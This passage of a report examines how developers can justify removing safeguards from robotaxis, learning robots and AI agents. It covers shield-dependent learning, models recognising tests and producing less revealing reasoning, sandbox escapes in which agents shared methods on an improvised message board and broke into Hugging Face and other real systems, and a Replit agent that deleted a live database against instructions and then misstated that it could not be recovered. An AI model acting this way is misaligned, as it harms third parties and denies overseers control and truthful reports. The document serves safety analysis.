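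The paper gives a rougher example for cars on public roads. A decision maker who is 80% confident that accidents will happen no more than once per 100 million kilometres, and who accepts a 10% risk of an accident during testing, can plan for three times as much driving as the cars have already completed. One month without an accident in one car would justify running three cars the next month and, if they also had no accidents, nine the month after. After those 13 car-months, the nine cars could run for another 4.3 months. The approximation works only for about the first 100 car-months, or a million kilometres.

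Beyond that point, the prior belief becomes hard to defend. A simple emergency brake in a mine might have no dangerous faults, but *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that driverless-car software, which uses machine learning for a complicated task, cannot be expected to be fault-free. A developer can instead claim that the accident rate is below some small limit. However, no amount of accident-free driving will then improve the forecast beyond that limit, so further confidence has to come from simulation, analysis of the software and other evidence.

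Even well-funded experts can be very wrong about a system before it operates. Bishop and colleagues mention early Space Shuttle software that had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy its rocket. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, by the same researchers, adds the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima. The manufacturer's safety analysis of the Therac-25 was also very wrong. An 80% or 92% belief should therefore come with an explanation of its basis, and preferably from someone who doesn't gain by expanding the fleet.

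The model also treats a single accident as proof that the system has faults, which reduces confidence to zero. That is reasonable early on, when an accident would be alarming, but any large fleet will eventually have one even if it is acceptably safe. The people sharing the road with the test cars bear the risk while the company collects its evidence. Calculations can be used to limit that risk to 5% or 10%, but someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

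### Changed conditions and unfamiliar failures

Bootstrapping depends on the future resembling the past, which is a problem when software changes often and fleets move to new cities. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for a middle course between reusing all the old evidence and discarding it. In their example, a car that has driven in a city all winter continues there in summer with the same software. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because weather and traffic data show fewer difficult situations in summer.

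If an assessor believes that a car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter, and holds certain other beliefs about its failure rate, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding the 1,000 winter scenarios raises that confidence to 89.9%, and further winter driving hardly helps. The ratio of roughly eight to one depends on the assessor's beliefs, so it shouldn't be applied to another fleet. It also depends on the new conditions being no worse than the old ones. A developer who removes a safeguard usually can't assume that, since the safeguard was there because conditions would be worse without it.

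A different problem with AI agents is that nobody can list in advance all the ways they might fail. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) treats new kinds of failure like undiscovered species. If a collector has caught 1,000 butterflies and 30 are the only ones of their species in the collection, the next butterfly has roughly a 3% chance of belonging to a species not yet caught. Similarly, if many kinds of failure have each appeared only once in testing, that suggests there are more kinds to come.

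Testers also tend to look at the results as they arrive and stop when the numbers are good. This makes an ordinary 95% bound invalid, because each look is another chance to get a misleadingly good result. The new method works like the account of a gambler who keeps betting that the chance of a new kind of failure has fallen below a chosen threshold. The gambler loses money whenever a new kind appears and gains money when one doesn't. The odds are against the gambler until the chance has fallen that far, so a large balance is good evidence that it has. The resulting bound is valid whenever the tester stops.

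Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. An AI judge had helped sort the failures into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the next one had less than a 10% chance of containing a new kind of failure. That is a lot of testing for a loose target, since only about a fifth of the sessions had been candidates for containing any failure. Using a cheaper, less accurate judge for most of the checking cut the careful checks to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. The method also ignores severity, so a new kind of formatting mistake counts as much as a new way of deleting a database.

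The problem of repeated looks affects approval gates. In the system that Taneja and Weber describe, an agent may act unattended after enough consecutive clean approvals, and a rejection resets the count to zero. An operator who can tolerate a 10% failure rate would require 29 in a row, and one who can tolerate 2% would require 149.

An agent that fails exactly 10% of the time would still complete a run of 29 after an average of 202 approval decisions. Any agent that sometimes succeeds will eventually complete the run if the operator lets it keep trying, so the 95% confidence applies only to the first attempt at the run. Keeping the rejections in the calculation, which has been suggested as a possible change for a future version, would at least stop an agent from passing just by trying repeatedly.

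Even with a reliable upper bound on the failure rate per action, the risk over many actions can be large. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5% per action has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 unattended actions. Whether that matters depends on the kind of failure, which could be a badly worded comment or a lost database.

### Minor events as stand-ins for severe ones

Deaths are too rare to provide enough data in a reasonable time, so developers and regulators look at more common events. For every death on American roads, Kalra and Paddock's figures imply about 70 reported injuries and 170 reported crashes. A fleet would need about 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that its injury rate was no worse than the human average, compared with 275 million miles without a death to show the same for its death rate. Near misses and hard braking are more common still,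 so a fleet can collect useful data on them within weeks.

The usual reasoning is that only luck separates severe accidents from minor ones, so fewer minor accidents means fewer severe ones. This reasoning works best when both have the same cause. Blown fuses on the Chicago Therac-20, for example, were a very good indicator of the risk of radiation overdoses because the same software fault caused both.

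Using crashes as a stand-in for deaths works badly when the crashes have different causes. The ratio of crashes to deaths for human drivers reflects speeding, drink and tiredness. A robotaxi may instead crash because it fails to recognise a person lying in the road, and there is no reason to expect the same ratio. If a robotaxi has half as many crashes as human drivers but each is twice as likely to kill someone, it causes just as many deaths. To find out how likely its crashes are to kill, the developer would have to wait for enough deaths to measure, which the stand-in was supposed to make unnecessary.

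A safeguard can also change the ratio of injuries to contacts. Waymo's operators in Phoenix mostly prevented the more dangerous angled collisions, so scaling up from the contacts that still happened would have underestimated the injuries to expect without operators.

A stand-in measure can become unreliable when developers try to improve it directly. If a company rewards its engineers for reducing hard braking, they might make the car look further ahead, which is a real improvement, or make it slower to brake hard, which is dangerous, and either change would lower the count. It helps to track several measures that would be difficult to improve together without making the car safer, such as hard braking and how close the car comes to pedestrians.

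With language models, unlike cars, a tester can estimate how likely a particular query is to produce a harmful answer even if it has never yet produced one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the highest of these probabilities in a test set to forecast how the risk will grow as the model answers many more queries. A developer could track the same measure after release to spot a behaviour becoming more likely before it happens. The forecast requires the test queries to resemble the ones users will send, and the few most dangerous queries to follow a regular statistical pattern. Past usage may be a good guide to what ordinary customers will ask, but it is a poor guide to what someone deliberately looking for untested queries will try.

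## How a safeguard changes what the system learns and does

A safeguard sometimes increases a system's own rate of dangerous errors, which the calculations so far have treated as fixed. A system that learns while a safeguard blocks its mistakes may never learn to avoid them, and a system that can recognise a test may behave better during the test than afterwards. In either case, the harm after the safeguard is removed can exceed what even a correct catch rate would predict.

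### Learning while something blocks the mistakes

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more. It learns to avoid a harmful action mainly by taking it and losing reward, so a safeguard that blocks the action can also keep the program from learning to avoid it. Similarly, a learner driver whose instructor silently braked at every red light could go months without an accident and still not know to stop at one.

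In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) put a person between a learning program and three Atari games. They defined one catastrophe in each game: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and penalized the program for trying it. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker replaced the person for the rest of the training, which ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

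Programs with no supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the Blocker supervised them, the programs caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

Road Runner was harder partly because the program could score more by dying. A death at the right moment sends the player back to repeat part of the first level, where the program scored more than it could on the second. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths low for most of the training. After 16 million frames, the program came across a way of dying that the Blocker didn't recognise, and the death rate rose almost to the unsupervised level. A catch rate measured early in training would have been badly outdated by the end. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training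 examples, and the retrained version cut the average death rate twentyfold.

Saunders and colleagues meant the Blocker to stay on permanently, and they found that the trained Pong program still attempted about 1.2 catastrophes per 100 games despite the penalty for every attempt. In a separate comparison, they stopped blocking after the initial human supervision and kept only the penalty. Catastrophes became much rarer than with no supervision, but the rate did not appear to be approaching zero in any of the three games.

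In Pong, the cause was forgetting. Once the program stopped making the mistake, it stopped receiving the penalty, and further learning gradually overwrote what the penalty had taught it. Long after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move still drifted between one in a billion and 30%. When the researchers switched learning off, attempts fell to 0.3 per 100 games, and to none when the program also always chose its top-rated move. A penalty therefore removes much of the dependence on a safeguard but not all of it, and a developer who wants to remove the safeguard has good reason to switch off learning first.

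### Training a system to manage alone

Some safeguards are designed from the start to be removed. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a program to drive in a simulator, with an already trained driving program as its guardian. The guardian took over whenever the learner chose an action that the guardian was very unlikely to choose itself. The researchers also set a limit on takeovers and raised the penalty for them whenever the learner exceeded it.

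Without that limit, the learner drove straight for the edge of the road. This earned a high reward during training, because the guardian took over and the learner was credited with the reward for the guardian's driving. When the researchers tested the learner alone, it completed none of its drives. With the limit, it completed 85% of drives on unfamiliar roads, compared with 86% for the expert program that had supervised it.

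The learner had almost no collisions during training, but without the guardian it averaged 0.56 per drive, counting collisions with cones and warning triangles as well as vehicles. Some of that gap probably comes from the new roads. The expert that taught it averaged 1.26 per drive. The learner had become about as independent as the expert and somewhat safer, but neither was fit to drive on real streets.

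In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) changed the safeguard as the learner improved. An automatic teacher chose from a small set of ways to rescue the learner and moved to the next one when the learner was scoring well and needed little help. The researchers tested this on Frozen Lake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into the water, and Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft. The table shows average failures during training and success without a safeguard after training.

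| Safeguard during training | Frozen Lake: failures in training | Frozen Lake: success alone | Lunar Lander: failures in training | Lunar Lander: success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,076 | 77% | 1,229 | 90% |
| Worst single safeguard | 0 | 0% | 1.0 | 72% |
| Best single safeguard | 0 | 85% | 3.4 | 81% |
| Planned sequence | 0 | 96% | 1.6 | 88% |

The worst safeguard on Frozen Lake sent the learner back to the start whenever it came next to the water. The learner stayed perfectly safe but never explored far enough to find the goal. A gentler safeguard moved the learner back one step, which let it find the goal but also got it used to recovering from mistakes that would be irreversible on the real lake. The planned sequence began with the gentle safeguard and ended with the strict one, so the last stage of training was the closest to acting without a safeguard. In Lunar Lander,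 the worst safeguard kept the craft in a narrow column above the landing pad. It had the fewest failures in training, but its learners did worst afterwards because they had explored so little of the airspace.

These results depend on rescues that almost never fail. Finding a good sequence for Frozen Lake also required training 30 practice learners first, which is easy in a game but would be expensive with real vehicles.

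### Removing a safety filter from a robot

Recent work on robots tests the same problem with a safeguard called a safety filter, which corrects each dangerous command just before the robot carries it out. A common type uses a number h that measures how much room the robot has, such as its distance from the nearest obstacle. The filter allows any command that keeps

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant, and otherwise substitutes the closest command that does. The robot can approach an obstacle, but it has to slow down as the gap closes, and in theory h never falls below zero.

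Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles and tested it in 1,000 random layouts. When trained with only a filter, the robot succeeded in 98.8% of layouts with the filter on and 38.7% with it off. A robot trained and tested without a filter succeeded in 51.4%, so training with the filter made the robot worse at reaching the goal without it.

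Adding a penalty for commands that the filter had to correct made the robot much less dependent on the filter. It succeeded in 99.0% of layouts with the filter and 92.7% without it. A robot trained with the penalty but no filter reached 91.9%, so nearly all of the independence came from the penalty. The filter mainly prevented collisions during training. It also helped somewhat when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's movements, raising success from 87.6% to 91.7%. The team then used both the filter and the penalty to train a humanoid robot that avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running.

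The penalty works less well when several robots share a space. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) had three simulated robots cross an arena with four obstacles. When they removed the filter from a standard learner, every robot reached its goal, but there were collisions in 98.3% of episodes. Their implementation of the penalty from Yang and colleagues cut collisions to 44% of episodes, but the robots reached only 11% of their goals. In a crowded crossing, every route passes close to something, so a robot that avoids the penalty may hardly move. Yang and colleagues designed their method for a single robot, and with one robot it did nearly as well as the paper's new method.

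Gadipudi and colleagues trace the dependence to two gaps in what the learner sees. The first is action aliasing, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) analyses in detail. The filter turns many different dangerous commands into the same safe one, so a robot that proposes to drive straight at its neighbour gets a good result and may learn that the proposal was good. The second is that the filter keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so they never learn what to do in one.

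To close the first gap, the researchers trained the robots only on the commands they had carried out, after correction. Collisions without the filter fell from 98.3% of episodes to 8.0%. To close the second, they generated artificial near-collisions, recorded the filter's output for each and trained the robots to copy it, without acting any of them out. Collisions fell to zero. With 16 robots and two obstacles in the arena, the version trained without artificial near-collisions had a collision in every episode, compared with 7% of episodes for the full method.

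Robots using only their own local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, 300 in each of six test settings. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the collision rate of about 0.17% overall and 1% in any one setting. These bounds are a little too low because each setting used only three separately trained programs. In 17 of 18 flights with real miniature drones, every drone ended at its goal and there was no contact.

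For robots with simple dynamics, the researchers also prove that the more closely a robot copies the filter, the lower its chance of a collision. The proof assumes that the artificial near-collisions cover the situations the robots will meet. That assumption is hard to check for a new place or a bigger fleet, so the robots still need testing in those conditions.

Another answer is to keep the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a suitable filter does not reduce final performance if the same filter stays on when the system is used. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots to cooperate with a permanent filter by choosing strategies that rarely trigger it. Dependence on a safeguard is a problem only if the safeguard will be removed. A safety driver is too expensive to keep, but a filter often takes little enough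 computing time to leave on. The one Gadipudi and colleagues used, however, needed 16.9 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond control cycle to coordinate 20 robots.

None of these experiments involved a coding agent or a robotaxi, and this kind of dependence develops only if the system learns while the safeguard is working. A finished model released behind an approval gate doesn't change each time a user refuses a command. The gate could still affect the next version if the company trains it on records of approved work. Those records would contain very few of the situations the gate prevented, which is the same gap in experience that Gadipudi and colleagues found in their robots.

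### Recognising a test

A language model can behave differently under supervision without having learned to depend on it. The model can recognise a test because its training text includes a great deal about AI testing and because artificial tests often look different from real use. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when researchers were testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is in use.

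The evidence comes largely from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the work. It distinguishes this from "oversight gaming", which is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. The distinction matters because a model can notice a test and still behave as it would have otherwise.

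Astra tried to get around restrictions much less often than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, an automated reviewer refused the model permission to run a command. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by trying something very similar again, and Astra never did. In another test, the model met a warning or an access restriction, and Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. The difference was largest on extremely hard hacking exercises that contained a tempting but forbidden shortcut, which Sol made a serious attempt to use in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

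Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported Apollo's conclusion that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

Whether that conclusion follows depends on how many of its tests the model recognises. Suppose it recognises a share q of them and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in the rest at the same rate as in real use. Recognition then hides misbehaviour as a safeguard with catch rate q would, and the real rate is 1/(1 − q) times the measured one. If q is 41.1%, the real rate is only 1.7 times the measured one. If a model passed 1,000 such tests without a failure, the 589 it didn't recognise would still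 count as evidence, and the upper bound on the real rate would rise from 0.3% to about 0.5%.

Apollo's conclusion looks too severe on that calculation, but q may be much higher than anyone can measure. OpenAI's measure counts only recognition that the model writes down, and OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. If q were actually 99%, only ten of those 1,000 clean tests would count, and the failure rate could still be about 26%. The formula also assumes that recognised and unrecognised tests are otherwise alike. The most dangerous temptations may be the hardest to make convincing, so models could recognise the most important tests most often.

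Developers try to make tests harder to recognise by designing them to resemble real use. OpenAI put Astra in workplace applications for messaging, email and sales, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. It also built several tests after Astra had finished training, so the model could not have practised those particular tests, though it could still recognise the type.

The most realistic evidence comes from more than 54,000 real Codex tasks from OpenAI's staff, which the company used to simulate releasing Astra internally. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than Sol, although it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. This is probably better evidence about ordinary coding than the hacking exercises are, because the tasks look less like tests. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the model's chain of thought, and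 Astra's had become less revealing, so some of the drop in flags could have come from the judge missing misbehaviour. OpenAI also cautions that outside customers use Codex differently from its staff.

### Trials with the safeguard off

If every intervention is counted as a failure, a supervised record can still provide some evidence about a system that has learned to depend on its safeguard. Turchetta and colleagues use this idea in a proof. Until the first rescue, a supervised attempt goes exactly as it would have gone alone, so the learner's chance of failing alone can't be higher than its chance of needing a rescue or failing under supervision. If an agent does 1,000 tasks, and in five of them a person steps in or something goes wrong, at most five would have gone wrong without the person.

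Counting every intervention as a harm gives an upper limit on the harm the system would do without the safeguard. This requires a complete record of the harm, and the limit is useful only when interventions are rare. Waymo's operators in Phoenix took over so often that counting every takeover as a collision gives a limit of about one collision every 225 miles. The argument also fails if the system behaves differently because it detects the safeguard.

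Turning the safeguard off where errors do no harm directly tests whether the system depends on it. Peng and colleagues did this after every round of training, on roads the learner hadn't practised on. This test is better than counting the dangerous actions a system proposes while supervised, because a good safeguard keeps the system away from the situations it would handle worst. The robots that collided in 98.3% of episodes had no collisions in training.

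OpenAI made a comparison of this sort in its workplace tests, which it ran with and without the written policy it normally gives its agents on when to stop and ask the user for approval. Without the policy, Sol's rate of harmful outcomes rose from 8.0% to 18.8%, while Astra's rose only from 3.0% to 3.4%. Astra's small overall increase doesn't show that it no longer needs the policy. Its rate of unauthorised transactions rose by more than half, from 4.3% to 6.8%, so purchases would be a poor place to start removing the policy.

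In a comparison like that, a model may behave well in both halves because it recognises both as tests. To address this as well, the developer has to disable the safeguard silently during what looks like ordinary work. For example, an approval gate could automatically accept a random sample of requests for actions that are easy to undo, after the usual delay and with the usual message. If the agent can't tell these requests from the others, it has no reason to behave differently. Someone who doesn't know which requests a person approved can then judge the results.

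Such a trial can include only actions whose errors are harmless, and a system that is careful with test files may be more or less careful with a payment. The developer would also have to keep the software version fixed, since further training could bring back a mistake that the system had stopped making, as it did in Pong. For actions too dangerous to include, the developer can make it appear to the system that an action has gone through while holding it for a person to check. This works for a prescription or a bank transfer, which can wait an hour without anyone noticing, but not for a car, because each turn of the wheel has immediate consequences that the system must deal with.

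## Sandboxes and the move to real systems

Developers usually test how software agents behave without supervision in a sandbox, so that the agents' mistakes do no harm. They often switch off other protections inside it to see what an agent can do, which leaves the sandbox as the only barrier. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems.

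### Building a sandbox

A sandbox has several layers because each one blocks different harms. The outer layer is a separate computing environment, usually a virtual machine or a container. A virtual machine runs its own operating system on shared hardware, while a container shares the core of its host's operating system and separates only the programs and files. Either should keep an agent from damaging the developer's computer, but a flaw in the shared core can let the agent escape a container, so virtual machines are generally safer for risky work.

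Limits on file access stop the agent from reading or deleting other files on the machine. Blocking the network stops it from sending out what it has read, attacking other systems or picking up instructions planted on a web page. A filtered network allows a short list of addresses and blocks the rest. Dummy credentials are passwords and access keys that look real but open nothing, so an agent can't use them to charge a customer's card even if the network is open. If an agent wipes a copy of a database, the developer loses only the time it takes to make another copy. An exact copy of customer records is still private, though, so invented records are safer if the other safeguards might let data out.

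The weak point of a sandbox is often something the agent needs from outside it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes that were virtual computers in the cloud, some with no internet access. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package service. That service could reach the internet, so the sandboxes' isolation depended on it.

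Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out stricter rules for anyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced protection against hacking. By default, the sandbox has no internet access and connects only to the service that runs the model, with the access keys stored outside it. Testers check this setup before every evaluation. They also ask the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

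Anthropic recommends testing at length whether a sandbox can be escaped, and the rule of three shows why. If 100 escape attempts all fail, the success rate could still be as high as about 3% per attempt. At that rate, 1,000 ordinary test runs could produce about 30 escapes if they tested the sandbox as hard as those attempts did.

Under the rules, testers should also tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than telling it that it has no access. The instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, when a claim of no access would be false.

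### Opening the sandbox in steps

Developers usually open a sandbox gradually, starting with permission to read real files and ending with access to production systems, the live systems customers depend on. Each step makes a new kind of harm possible, so each needs its own evidence.

| Step | New harm | Evidence to collect first |
|---|---|---|
| Reading real files | The agent sees private information and may repeat it in its work | How often it opens or repeats fake secrets planted among test files |
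| Writing to real files | It deletes or corrupts someone's work | A comparison of its changes with the task, and a practice restoration from backup |
| Using the network | It leaks information, attacks other systems or obeys a hostile web page | Its response to planted hostile pages, and tests of whether a monitor can stop it in time |
| Holding real credentials | It acts with a person's or company's authority | Which permissions its tasks really need, and whether it tries keys meant for other tasks |
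| Changing production systems | Its errors reach customers, and some are permanent | Silent running on live requests, then a trial limited to actions that staff can undo |

Evidence from one step is of little use in predicting the next. An agent that completes 1,000 tasks with the network off will leak no files, because it has no way to. A sealed sandbox has a catch rate of 100% for that harm, so the clean record puts no limit on how much harm could follow once the network is on. Logs of blocked connection attempts are more useful, because they show what the agent tried to do. But a log with no attempts is still weak evidence if the agent didn't try because it knew the network was off.

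The risk of one permission also depends on the others. An agent that can read a payroll file can't send it to anyone until it has network access. Turning on the network therefore changes the risk of the read access that the developer approved earlier, so the tests with planted secrets need repeating. The developer can instead remove one permission before adding another. For example, an agent that loses access to private files before it can browse the web has little to send.

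Before allowing internet access in tests of its unreleased models, Anthropic will work with outside testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its permitted scope. This condition concerns the monitor more than the agent, which makes sense for a hacking test, where nobody yet knows how the model will behave. But the monitor has to halt the run before the harm occurs, for example before the agent emails a customer list.

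The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access. Cai and Satter reported for Reuters in August that this followed the institute's standard procedures, so the agents had not escaped from anything. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was allowed to go online, but in one test it took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

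### What a sandbox leaves out

The simulated people in a sandbox's inbox change their minds halfway through a task or forward a message to the wrong colleague only if testers think to script it. A closed network also keeps out web pages written to hijack an agent, so unless testers think to add them, an agent can pass every test without encountering one.

Mistakes are also easier to undo in a sandbox than on a live system. If an agent in a sandbox deletes a table, notices the mistake and restores the table from a backup, a tester who scores only the final state will record a success. On a live system, customers may have placed orders in the meantime, and the backup won't contain them. Some effects, such as a sent message or a leaked password, cannot be undone.

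Shared resources are harder to imitate because they involve other agents. OpenAI's agents were mostly meant to work alone, each in its own sandbox, but many of them could reach the same package service. In May 2026, some began using it as an improvised message board, leaving files there for others to find. By 4 July, the agents' activity had overloaded the service, and it stopped working. A test of one agent in one sandbox would not have shown the messages or the overload.

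The message board also broke the rule of three's assumption that runs are independent, because an agent that found a way past a restriction could tell the others. Some agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left. This didn't prevent the breach, because the agents that stayed could use whatever any of them discovered.

### Deleted production data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people write and host software in a web browser. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without permission. By his account, it deleted his live database anyway, which held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him the data could not be restored, but he was able to recover it.

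The agent was developing the application on the live database instead of a copy, and only an instruction in a conversation protected the real records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was introducing automatic separation between development and production databases. He also promised easier restoration from backups and a mode for planning changes without making any. The separation is the most important of these changes because it works even when the agent ignores the user's instructions.

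A 2026 case was worse in one respect, because the records belonged to a company that had no part in the test. Claude Opus 4.7 was taking a hacking test whose fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. The test environment was supposed to be offline but had internet access. Anthropic reported in September that the model attacked the real company, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

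Lemkin could restore his own database, but a developer whose agent damages a stranger's system can't restore it and may not know whom to warn. A closed network would have prevented the attack, regardless of what the model inferred about its target.

### Escapes from test environments

The Opus 4.7 attack was one of several that came to light after OpenAI's disclosure in July. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, mainly with an internal research model that it never meant to release. The agents ran without the full protections of its public products. They got past the network restrictions, shared their methods and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for answers to the test. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator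 access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

OpenAI had early warnings. An internal team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. When the package service failed in July, the security staff who responded didn't know how significant those observations were. They rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, the agents had set up another message board. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected the alert to the breach.

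The tests encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have no known solution. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An agent that keeps trying to finish an impossible task will eventually try things that nobody intended. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that every challenge has a solution, and OpenAI is training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task appears broken.

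In a test it built after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with its product protections, meaning ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. In the terms used earlier, that is like a catch rate above 99%. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That comparison may be a little generous, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

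Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had described another escape a day earlier. The company had paused a different unreleased model after the model left a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

In response, Anthropic reviewed its own records of 141,006 test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Irregular, a company that builds and helps run such tests, had supplied the test environment. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left it connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. The first two organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions.

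Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500, but this is a poor estimate of how often the models would attack a real system. The total counts runs in which Claude could have got online, whether or not it did. The search also missed a set of runs with internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

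In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had been misinformed and mostly described the systems they attacked as simulated. After learning more, it withdrew that judgement in September. It now thinks the models were reckless in pursuing their task and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

In its most worrying example, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Researchers reran the model from points in the original transcript and added clues that it was on the real internet. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily, but its behaviour didn't change much until the evidence was unambiguous. Mythos 5 may have behaved badly partly because it repeatedly reasoned that it was in a test, whereas the usual worry is that a model will behave well because it recognises one.

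Another model had seemed reassuring in July because it stopped once it realised its target was real. When the researchers reran parts of that transcript, the model kept attacking in most reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The improvement is probably real, but the newer models took those actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The test therefore doesn't show how often they would do the same on the internet.

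Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one safeguard, the configuration of the test environment, and paused its cybersecurity tests while it added others. A classifier now checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the earlier incidents, this kind of live blocking reliably caught the behaviour. A different monitor, which reviews the models' reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may therefore repeat the agent's mistakes. Blocking the network connection avoids this risk because it doesn't depend on the reasoning of either.

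OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and isolated its sandboxes more strongly. It now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models in all tests that involve tools. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which addresses the mistake it made in early July.

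### Whether EU law covers these tests

The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo). Two days later, the Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, MLex reported. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already provided documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office reportedly found them insufficient.

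Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests so far and was still assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The companies have a good argument that the Act doesn't cover the tests. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* quotes Article 2(8), under which the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. Anthropic's incidents happened in tests it runs before release, and the main model in OpenAI's incident was for internal research only. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI's breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules for this reason.

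The exemption may end before a public launch, because Apollo argues that the Act can apply once a company releases a system internally. If staff were already using a model for ordinary work, the company would find it harder to claim that everything it did with that model was pre-release testing. Whether this helps the Commission depends on how the companies were using each model at the time.

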